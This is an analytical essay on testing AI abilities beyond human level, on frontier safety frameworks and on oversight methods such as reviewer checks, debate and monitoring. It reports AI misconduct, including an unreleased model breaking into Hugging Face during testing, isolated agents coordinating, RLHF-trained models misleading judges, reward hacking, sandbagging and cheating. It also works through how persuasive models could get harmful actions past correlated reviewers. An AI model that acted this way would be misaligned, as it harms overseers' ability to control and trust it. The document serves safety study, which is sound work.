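Here β is the answering model's strength, α is the other model's strength at writing difficult questions, and δ adjusts for the individual question. σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. An answer has a 50% chance of surviving when β equals α + δ.

In the experiment, eight models each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, 352 in total, and the other models made 2,464 attempts to answer them. Human judges with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science spent about 90 hours on the disputes. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' results in three mathematics competitions. This was a fairly easy test of the method, since the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and almost any sensible method would put them in roughly the right order.

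The results for weak judges are more informative. Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with each model in turn, to imitate people judging systems far more capable than themselves. Even when the judge was GPT-3.5, the worst of the eight models at answering questions, the ranking barely changed, and its correlation with the original was at least 0.98. However, nobody had trained the stronger models to mislead the judge.

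The method assumes that a wrong answer contains an error someone can demonstrate from a short extract. That is usually true of a proof or a computer program, but a business plan can be bad without containing a false statement, and the quality of a novel is even harder to dispute in this way.

Even in mathematics, this kind of test depends on critics finding the errors. Marro and colleagues looked at 3,779 pairs of answers that no critic had refuted, with both answers in a pair addressing the same question. A model acting as judge found that the two answers contradicted each other in 160 pairs (4.2%), so at least one answer in each of those pairs must have been wrong. Among the leading models the share was at most 0.4%, which could mean that they made few mistakes or made the same ones. If the best model makes an error that no other model can detect, its answer counts as correct. A model could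 also learn to hide its errors from a limited judge, as Marro and colleagues warn, and would then look more capable than it is.

The rules can also give a strong model too low a rating. A correct answer loses if the judges agree that it is too obscure to check, which would penalize a model that reasons in steps too large for them to follow. The experiment had no human contestants, so it cannot show whether any of the models is superhuman.

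### Choosing a test

The right method depends on what decides success and how soon anyone can observe it.

| Method | What it can establish | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head competition | Who is better, and by how much, even when no person can judge the play | Low between programs, high with human experts | Opponents nobody has tried |
| Formal checking | That a proof is correct | Checking is cheap, but writing the formal proof can be laborious | Whether the problem was worth solving |
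| Critique by other models | Whose answers survive attack by the other models | About $3,300 and 90 hours of judging for eight models | Errors that no critic finds |
| Delayed outcomes | Whether a diagnosis or forecast came true | Months or years of follow-up | Advice that nobody took |
| Randomised trials with people | The average effect on what people believe or do | Many participants for each system | Rare or slow effects, and harms too serious to risk |
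| Open-world tests | That a system can complete a particular real task | Under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, plus expert time | How often it would succeed |

Randomised trials are especially useful for testing persuasion because they can show whether an AI persuades better than any human without anyone judging its arguments. For long projects, an open-world test can show whether an agent finishes the project, and later outcomes can show whether the result was good.

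Tacit judgment is the hardest of the three to test above the human level. Experts may prefer the more familiar of two pieces of work. Where no measurable result can replace their opinion, they could mistake a model's better judgment for eccentricity.

### What a careful claim includes

Whatever the method, a defensible claim about ability specifies the system, the family of tasks, the conditions, the comparison group and any untested areas. The system includes the software around the model, which made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The conditions include the budget, the time allowed and any human help.

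The reaction to Anthropic's compiler shows what happens when part of this is missing. In two weeks and for about $20,000, the agents wrote a compiler that could handle the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a product well below professional standards. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the dispute to confusion about what the experiment measured. The experiment was strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified task, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software fit for everyday use.

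A careful claim about the iPhone test would be that Claude Opus 4.6, running in OpenClaw with its accounts already set up, published one simple app for about $1,000 with one avoidable hint. The test had no human comparison group, so the result does not support calling the agent superhuman. The test also did not cover complicated apps. Apple raised no serious objections, so the test did not show how the agent would respond to a rejection.

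The experiments with elite debaters support a claim of superhuman persuasion if the claim names the models and is limited to short typed conversations with strangers about policy, with the models responding at full speed. The claim should describe spoken conversation and listeners who already trust the persuader as untested, not as beyond the models' abilities.

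## Which abilities do safety frameworks test before release?

The largest developers use frontier safety frameworks, their published policies for handling the gravest risks from their most advanced models, to decide whether a model is safe to release. Unlike selling a model, making this decision often requires showing what it can't do.

A safety framework lists dangerous abilities. For each one, the company sets a capability threshold, the level at which it requires stronger safeguards, and tests whether new models have reached it. An ability missing from the list has no threshold, so the framework requires no extra safeguards however strong a model becomes at it.

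OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each ability it tracks. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused work on Astra, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). After more tests, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, which meant the model needed stronger safeguards for its release that month.

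If OpenAI had instead found that Astra could out-argue any living politician, the Preparedness Framework would not have required the company to act, though it could still have done so under its other policies.

### Four lists compared

The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also has "research categories" for abilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. Constantin reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework on 18 August 2026, but the company still used the existing version to classify Astra in September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union.

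The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one covers automated research. None covers persuasion or cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated in April 2026, has "critical" levels for severe harm and lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. The EU Code of Practice names four main risks and also has a longer list of capabilities and propensities, which researchers have compared with public benchmarks.

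| Ability | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion or manipulation | Not in the Preparedness Framework; named in the legal document, without risk tiers | No threshold | Exploratory critical level | One of the four main risks |
| Long-range autonomy | Research category; part of the loss-of-control tiers | Part of the misalignment threshold | No level of its own | Listed |
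| AI research | Tracked, with High and Critical thresholds | Threshold | Two critical levels | Listed |
| Evasion of oversight | Research category; part of the loss-of-control tiers | Part of the misalignment threshold | Tracked level for stealth and awareness of its situation | Listed |

AI research is the only one of these abilities for which all three companies have a separate threshold, and they define it differently. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running, or if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". OpenAI does not specify which scientists the agent would have to beat. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles,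 plausibly because of automation. If AI tripled the pace of progress, it could cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's condition on speed.

None of these definitions mentions tacit judgment, but a model could hardly replace a whole research staff without it. Tests that measure only programming would therefore miss part of what the thresholds describe.

Companies don't always test everything a threshold covers. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now it evaluates only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. Anthropic also argues, more convincingly, that faster AI research could quickly produce the other threats.

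The consequences of crossing a threshold differ too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not adopt adequate safeguards before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

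### OpenAI drops persuasion and DeepMind adds it

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion. The company removed persuasion in April 2025, when it introduced five criteria for tracking an ability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) says the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

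OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria, but did not assess it against each one. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It now relies on rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigns, and investigations of influence operations. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

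In September 2025, Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a category for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "in identified high stakes contexts" (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) later explained that, as AI becomes part of everyday life, the company needs to know that people can't use it to manipulate others harmfully.

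The two companies disagree less than these decisions suggest. Google DeepMind also believes that manipulation causes harm more slowly than some other threats and that society can defend itself, so it recommends only moderate security for a highly manipulative model. OpenAI made a similar argument about society as part of its case for removing persuasion altogether. In practice, only DeepMind's framework commits the company to checking new models for the ability to manipulate people.

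OpenAI's decision fits the evidence that changes of opinion mostly fade within months. But some harms take only a moment, such as when an attacker tricks an employee into revealing a password. The Preparedness Framework partly covers such harms, because its research category for long-range autonomy includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed" (attacks that trick people into helping).

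Regulation led OpenAI to list manipulation as a risk again, but not to test for it before release. The risk appears in OpenAI's legal document, which sets a much lower threshold by covering incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm only for the other three risks, and believes that monitoring after release may be the best way to deal with manipulation. This view has some merit, since an influence operation also needs accounts, money and an audience, none of which is part of a model. But monitoring can catch a campaign only after it has begun.

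### What DeepMind's manipulation tests can decide

Google DeepMind links its new threshold to the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, in which Gemini 3 Pro changed more minds about public policy than information cards did, but was not significantly more persuasive when explicitly told to manipulate. These results do not show whether the model reaches DeepMind's threshold, which requires the ability to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations and thereby cause severe harm. The framework does not say how large a change counts as substantial. The participants also had little to lose, as they must in any ethical experiment, so someone has to judge what the results imply for people whose savings or safety are at stake.

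The comparison group is also a problem because DeepMind defines added harm relative to a world without generative AI, and that world contains skilled human manipulators as well as reading material. A model could be far more persuasive than an information card and still add little to what a fraudster can already do. It could also do more damage than the study suggests if someone trained it for persuasion or used it to build a relationship over months.

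### The case for a short list

For every ability on its list, a company needs a plausible account of how it would cause harm, a test, people who can interpret the results and a set of safeguards. With 20 specialists, a company can assign five to each of four abilities, but only one to each of 20. Companies now release models more often, and OpenAI wants automated tests that can keep up, but a persuasion trial needs hundreds of new conversations for every model.

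A threshold that nobody can measure may be worse than none, because staff will learn to ignore a test that flags every model, and a test that never flags one may give false reassurance.

Developers also keep the list short to focus on the most severe harms. OpenAI sets a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and handles other harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. When Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation, it also refined its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance.

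Measurability is the hardest of OpenAI's five criteria to defend, because it describes the current state of testing, while the other four describe the harm. A dangerous ability can be hard to measure, and leaving it off the list removes one reason to develop a better test. OpenAI's research categories partly solve this problem, because the company promises to invest in measuring those abilities. Persuasion is not among them, although OpenAI says it still studies it elsewhere. DeepMind compromises differently, by keeping manipulation on its list with an exploratory threshold and admitting that the science is immature.

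### The inability argument

Until recently, companies justified releases mainly by what their models could not do. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models' own limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release in the areas it tracked. Google DeepMind still accepts the risk from a model that reaches none of its levels, on the grounds that "it should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. This is an inability argument, which has three premises and a conclusion:

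1. Causing the harm requires ability A.
2. If the system had ability A, test T would reveal it.
3. The system fails test T.
4. Therefore the system lacks ability A, and the harm is beyond its reach.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but gaps in coverage cast doubt mainly on the premise that the harm requires ability A. DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and sets each critical level at the minimum abilities needed. A system without ability A could still cause the harm if there is another way that nobody foresaw. For example, a company might test whether a model can hack into a protected server, but the model could instead persuade an employee to send it the files.

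Poor elicitation can make a safety test underestimate a model, just as the standard harness made Astra look much weaker at ARC-AGI-3 than it was. To guard against this, OpenAI tests models at their highest settings, with the best available tools, in versions that rarely refuse requests. Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. A model might also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI would then either find a way to bring out the model's real ability or assume a cautiously high level of ability.

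A simple calculation shows how the two problems differ. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having the listed ability and an independent 20% chance of having an unlisted ability that could cause the same harm. The company tests only for the listed ability, and the model fails the test. Models without the listed ability always fail it.

| Chance that the test detects the listed ability | Chance the model has it anyway | Chance the model has at least one of the two abilities |
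|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 11% | 29% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 22% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 20% |

Better elicitation that raises the detection rate from 90% to 99% removes most of the remaining doubt about the listed ability but hardly changes the overall risk. Even a crude test for the unlisted ability, with a 50% chance of detecting it, would reduce the overall risk from 22% to 13% if the model failed that test too. These numbers are invented, and treating the two abilities as independent may overstate the risk. If abilities tend to improve together, a model that fails one test is also less likely to have the other ability.

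Passing a test does not prove that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's o3 beat most expert virologists on a written exam, but in a separate trial, AI models gave beginners no clear advantage in the laboratory. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has.

Informal assumptions that a model can't do something can also be wrong. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI has since required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% extra computing. Inability arguments are attractive partly because a company that is sure a model can't cause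 harm can skip such monitoring and save the money.

### When models pass the tests

Easy tests are useful for ruling out an ability. A model that cannot carry out a simple step of a research project presumably can't run the whole project. But once models pass, the test can't be used to argue that they lack the ability, and it may not show whether they can handle the harder steps. When a safety test is saturated, a company therefore loses the evidence that was easiest to gather, just as it becomes more urgent to know whether models have the ability.

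In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold in the company's earlier policy. It added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had made the same point in the system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) for Opus 4.6 and its predecessor. To avoid relying on these judgments alone, Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

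Other developers rely on judgment as well. OpenAI used expert assessments alongside its test results when it concluded that Astra might be Critical. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. Google DeepMind can judge whether its models are near the thresholds for AI research by looking at how much they have sped up its own work. It reasons that no outside group is likely to try much harder than DeepMind itself to use the models for AI research. METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 also relied partly on what Anthropic told it.

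People who use a model every day may notice failures that no benchmark covers, as Epoch AI's staff did when they tried to hand over their own work. But a company's employees may have a financial interest in a release, and they may not yet have learned how to get the best from a new model (the elicitation problem). Suppose a company asks 20 of its researchers whether a model could replace a colleague, and all of them say no. Even if they were a random sample, up to about 14% of all its researchers might disagree, at the 95% confidence level. The more serious problem is that the 20 researchers have seen the same model fail in the same ways, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

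Measured results are more objective but take longer to obtain. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", and OpenAI calls its measure of accelerated progress a lagging indicator. By the time such evidence exists, the company has already been using the model internally, perhaps for months.

### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

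An outside reviewer can check whether a company's judgment is sound. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and gives some reviewers unpublished material. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and later reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). In both cases, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

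In October 2026 METR reviewed the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings from a newer Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

METR had much less confidence in the evidence behind the claim. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

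One can accept the conclusion that risk is low and still doubt the methods behind it. But reliable methods matter more as the risk rises, and Anthropic's models are becoming more capable. Anthropic's policy allows a simple argument based heavily on limited capabilities when a risk first becomes plausible, and calls for other evidence, such as monitoring, as the risk becomes harder to rule out. METR's review suggests that in July the case for low risk still depended mostly on limited capabilities. Anthropic has since released a more capable model, Mythos 5.2.

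## What happens to oversight when the dangerous ability is untested?

If a company cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it has to rely more on oversight, in which people or other AI systems check what the model does. But oversight also depends on limits to the model's abilities. For example, if a model is more persuasive than anyone has measured, a reviewer may approve a harmful action because the model justified it so well.

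### What each kind of check assumes

In human approval, a person reads an answer or a proposed action and accepts or rejects it. This fails if the model can persuade the reviewer to accept something they should reject. AI systems have beaten champion debaters at changing strangers' opinions, but trained reviewers looking for faults might be much harder to persuade. Reviewers may also become less careful with a system that is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people checking such a system and concludes that meaningfully helping them is difficult.

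A reviewer can ask the model to reconsider, but according to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a model may treat the question itself as evidence that its first answer was wrong. If it then changes its answer, the reviewer can't tell whether it found a mistake or merely deferred to the reviewer.

Spot checks cover a sample of the work or a limited period, and rely on any harm showing up there. They work well against harm that is frequent and visible in single actions. An auditor who checks a random 1% of a system's actions has a 63% chance of seeing at least one of 100 harmful ones, but only a 1% chance of seeing a harmful action that happens once.

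Oversight is less likely to catch harm that builds up slowly. Suppose an AI system manages a company's purchasing, and an auditor examines one week's orders every quarter. The auditor would probably notice an inflated price, but could miss a year of reasonable-looking orders that together left the company dependent on a single supplier. Whether a system could cause this, on purpose or by accident, depends partly on how well it plans over long periods, which researchers have hardly measured.

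A company can also have several reviewers check the same work. If two reviewers each miss one error in ten, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. But AI reviewers' mistakes are often not independent. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time. Three judges that accurate would reach about 97% by majority vote if their mistakes were independent, but the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

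Independence also requires that supposedly separate AI systems do not work together. Agents that were meant to be isolated coordinated during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, according to the METR investigation summarised in Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Three checks on 10,000 harmful actions

Suppose an AI system attempts 10,000 harmful actions, and each one has to get past two human reviewers and an automated check. Each of the three misses 5% of harmful actions, independently of the others. The expected number that get through is 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1.25.

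Now suppose the company measured those miss rates on an older model. The new model is much more persuasive, though nobody has tested this, and each human reviewer misses 40% of its harmful actions. The automated check ignores the model's explanations and still misses 5%. The company still expects about one harmful action to get through, but the number is now 10,000 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05, or 80, which is 64 times as many as before.

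Both calculations assume independent errors. If each human reviewer misses a share p of harmful actions, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

A correlation of 0 means that the errors are independent, and 1 means that both reviewers miss exactly the same actions.

| How errors overlap | Harmful actions that get through if each human misses 5% | If each human misses 40% |
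|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 1.25 | 80 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between the two humans | 13 | 140 |
| Both humans miss the same actions | 25 | 200 |
| Both humans also miss everything the automated check misses | 500 | 500 |

In the last row, the human reviewers add nothing because the automated check alone would let through the same 500 actions. Persuasion could raise both the miss rates and the correlation, since an explanation that convinces one reviewer is likely to convince the other.

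These numbers are invented. An untested ability can also be weaker than people fear. If the new model explained itself badly and each human reviewer missed only 2% of its harmful actions, about 0.2 harmful actions would get through, and the company might be paying for a reviewer it didn't need. To find out, it could plant known harmful actions, with explanations written by the new model, among the reviewers' ordinary work. If a reviewer caught all of 60 planted actions, the true miss rate would probably be below 5%.

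### Training on human approval

The best-known evidence that training a model can make reviewers miss a larger share of its errors is now two years old, and later work has weakened it. It concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give answers that people approve of. Because human ratings are expensive, most of the ratings usually come from an automatic substitute.

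In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task | Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after training |
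|---|---|---|
| Reading, with approval from a model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, with approval from a general-purpose model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the model's answers after training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The programming students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors. Wen and colleagues warn that a developer who spot-checks outputs may likewise be misled into thinking the model has improved.

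Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious flaws in this experiment. In the reading task, the software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model that supplied the approval never saw the passages. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could earn approval only by sounding convincing.

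Chandna and colleagues fixed these flaws in one of the three settings and switched to a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the model gaining approval at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the human part of the study or retest the other two settings. They still consider the underlying risk plausible but think the original figures greatly exaggerate it.

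The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. It may be more relevant to supervising superhuman systems, where the judge may also lack the knowledge to check an answer. Even this is uncertain, because when Chandna and colleagues made the missing information unavailable again while keeping the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as approval rose.

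*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar conflict between pleasing people and informing them. Training on human feedback increased the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On one of the benchmarks, it also made four kinds of misleading language more common, including unverified claims. The study measured how the model wrote, not how often a careful reviewer would have missed an error.

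### Debate between two AI systems

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems more capable than the people overseeing them, often with help from AI. One of the best-studied methods is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns arguing in front of a human judge, who picks the winner. Training rewards each system only for winning.

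The hope behind debate is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. Suppose one system says a bridge design is safe and supports this with 200 pages of calculations. The judge could never check them all, but the opposing system needs to find only one serious mistake, and the judge then has to check only that step.

Debate could also make it less important to know how persuasive a model is. If both debaters are copies of the same model, any extra skill at arguing is available to both the honest and the dishonest side. A single adviser has no opponent, so greater persuasiveness can make its wrong answers more convincing.

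*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had human judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar task with human judges and AI debaters.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest of these experiments, in which people judged debates about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the subject. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Every question had two possible answers, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

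| Debate | Comparison | Judges' accuracy in the comparison | Judges' accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden story, human debaters (2023) | One human adviser | 74% | 84% |
| Hidden story, AI debaters (2023) | One AI adviser | 80% | 78% |
| Hidden story, AI debaters (2024) | No help | 60% | 88% |
| Science and technology, AI debaters (2026) | The same judges before the debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |

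The 28-point gain in 2024 is impressive, but part of it probably comes from information in the debaters' arguments, since the debaters could read a text that the judges could not. In the 2026 experiment, debate helped the judges go from below chance to only somewhat above it, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern for claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many judges had strong opinions. Debate raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3.

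The most encouraging result is that judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, although they became less accurate when a single adviser was made more persuasive. So if a company doesn't know how persuasive its model is, it has a reason to prefer debate to a single adviser, at least while the debaters and judges resemble those in the experiments.

Combining the votes of several human judges also helps. Carro and colleagues gave more weight to the more confident judges, and the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Confident individual judges were also right more often. In a larger pool of participants, 61.3% were right after a debate, compared with 75.0% of the most confident 28%. A company could accept confident verdicts sooner and examine the rest more closely, though a quarter of the confident ones would still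 be wrong.

### When debate fails

Judges respond to presentation as well as evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read an AI debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side presented its case in a style designed to exploit a common bias. The style moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether the side was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. Only 30% of the readers could identify which side was using it, and those who did were less likely to choose that side.

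The order of speaking seemed to matter even more. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. But each of the four stories had a fixed order of speakers, so some of this difference may come from the stories. The study also included only presentations that had changed at least one AI model's verdict, which may make the 8.6-point effect larger than it would be in an ordinary debate.

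A more basic problem is that the opponent in a debate can't always expose a falsehood. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) notes that some false arguments are so tangled that an honest debater can't efficiently show the judge where the error is. Pointing out the disputed step also does little for a judge who can't follow it, and the paper cites earlier work suggesting that debate helps only judges with a certain minimum ability.

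Replacing people with weaker AI judges would be much cheaper, but the results are mixed. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The drop was not quite statistically significant.

Adding more AI judges does not necessarily help. Carro and colleagues found that panels of identical models did no better with seven members than with three, and became significantly less accurate when they had to reach a consensus. Judges who were right but outnumbered often gave up the correct answer. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels that combined different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. Using different models seems to matter more than adding judges, as one would expect if identical judges make the same errors.

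Debate looks promising as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. When the judge worked alone, the trained model learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy eventually fell while its rewards kept rising. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

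Debate worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In earlier, unrestricted trials, the critic learned to win almost every time, so the judge was no longer distinguishing good solutions from bad ones. The researchers could see this because they had an answer key for the math problems. A company that used debate to judge political advice or research plans would have no answer key.

### How large a gap can a judge handle?

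Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the outcome of a debate changes with the abilities of the judge and the debaters, all of which were AI models. They gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If the judge's rating is J and the debaters' rating is D, then:

chance that the judge is right = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J) / 400))

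A judge rated equal to the debaters is right half the time. A judge rated 200 points higher is right 76% of the time, and one rated 200 points lower is right 24% of the time. At 24%, the debaters are actively misleading the judge, who does worse than random guessing.

These ratings measure skill at judging or debating, which may differ from general ability. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at any such game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise with general ability, and finally level off.

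On a set of questions about popular misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. Engels and colleagues had expected the debating result because a stronger debater also faces a stronger opponent. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, while on a fourth, more capable models were not much better in either role. If the pattern holds for future models, a company could improve oversight by improving the judge, even without knowing exactly how persuasive the debaters are.

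Engels and colleagues also considered a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. They estimated that oversight through debate would succeed 51.7% of the time for a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. That is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who picked at random would be right 50% of the time.

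To apply the formula to a new system, a company needs ratings for the skill at issue, and a general score can't replace them. If the company believes its judge is 200 points ahead, it expects a 76% chance of a correct verdict. That chance falls to 24% if the debaters are 400 points better at misleading judges than the company assumed, and rises to 91% if they are 200 points worse. The experiments used models from early 2025 and earlier and did not include human judges, so they can't show which of these errors is more likely for a new system and a human supervisor.

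### Do weak domains limit the danger?

Some researchers think that a system's weaknesses could make up for gaps in oversight. Morris and colleagues, who proposed the jaggedness index, suggest that a highly jagged system may be less likely to escape human control than one with even abilities, because it would be a specialist that needed people to do whatever it could not. For example, a system that is very good at finding security flaws but loses track of its plans within a day would need someone to keep the project going, and that person could notice a problem and stop.

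A system's dependence on people for a skill it lacks is a real protection as long as they are its only source of that skill and understand what they are helping with. The protection is weaker if other software can supply the skill, as a separate planning program did for Cicero, Meta's *Diplomacy* player. It can also disappear quickly, as when leading models went from learning almost nothing from practice at the card game *Earthborne Rangers* to improving clearly within a few months. Dependence on people also does little to prevent accidents. Morris and colleagues warn that a system with superhuman skill in a narrow field but little common sense might pursue its goal without anticipating the consequences.

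A related argument is that catastrophic plans require many skills at once, so a company may need to find only one serious weakness in its system. Morris and colleagues observe that planning a biological attack takes both reasoning and specialist knowledge. Suppose a plan has six steps, each needing a different skill, and the system succeeds at five of them 95% of the time but at the sixth only 2% of the time. The whole plan then succeeds about 1.5% of the time, and perfecting the other five skills would raise that only to 2%. The company could leave persuasion unmeasured if it had reliable evidence of a weakness in another skill the plan requires.

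This is a form of inability argument. It holds if every route to the harm needs the weak skill, the test has brought out the system's best performance, and failed attempts are rare or easy to notice. At a 1.5% chance of success per attempt, 100 independent attempts would give about a 79% chance of at least one success, although they would also give overseers many chances to notice. If the weak skill improved from 2% to 50%, a single attempt would succeed 39% of the time. Morris and colleagues recommend tracking a system's lowest abilities as well as its highest, because improvement in the lowest may mean that the system is becoming able to carry out complex plans.

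Others place more trust in monitoring, which can catch behaviour that tests were not designed to find. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review detected many cases of cheating and helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The Decoder reports that METR has since documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious.

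Monitoring is the most useful of these protections when an ability is untested, because the company does not need to know in advance which ability is dangerous. But the company has to switch it on, which OpenAI had not done for the model that broke into Hugging Face, and monitors also miss some of what they are meant to catch.

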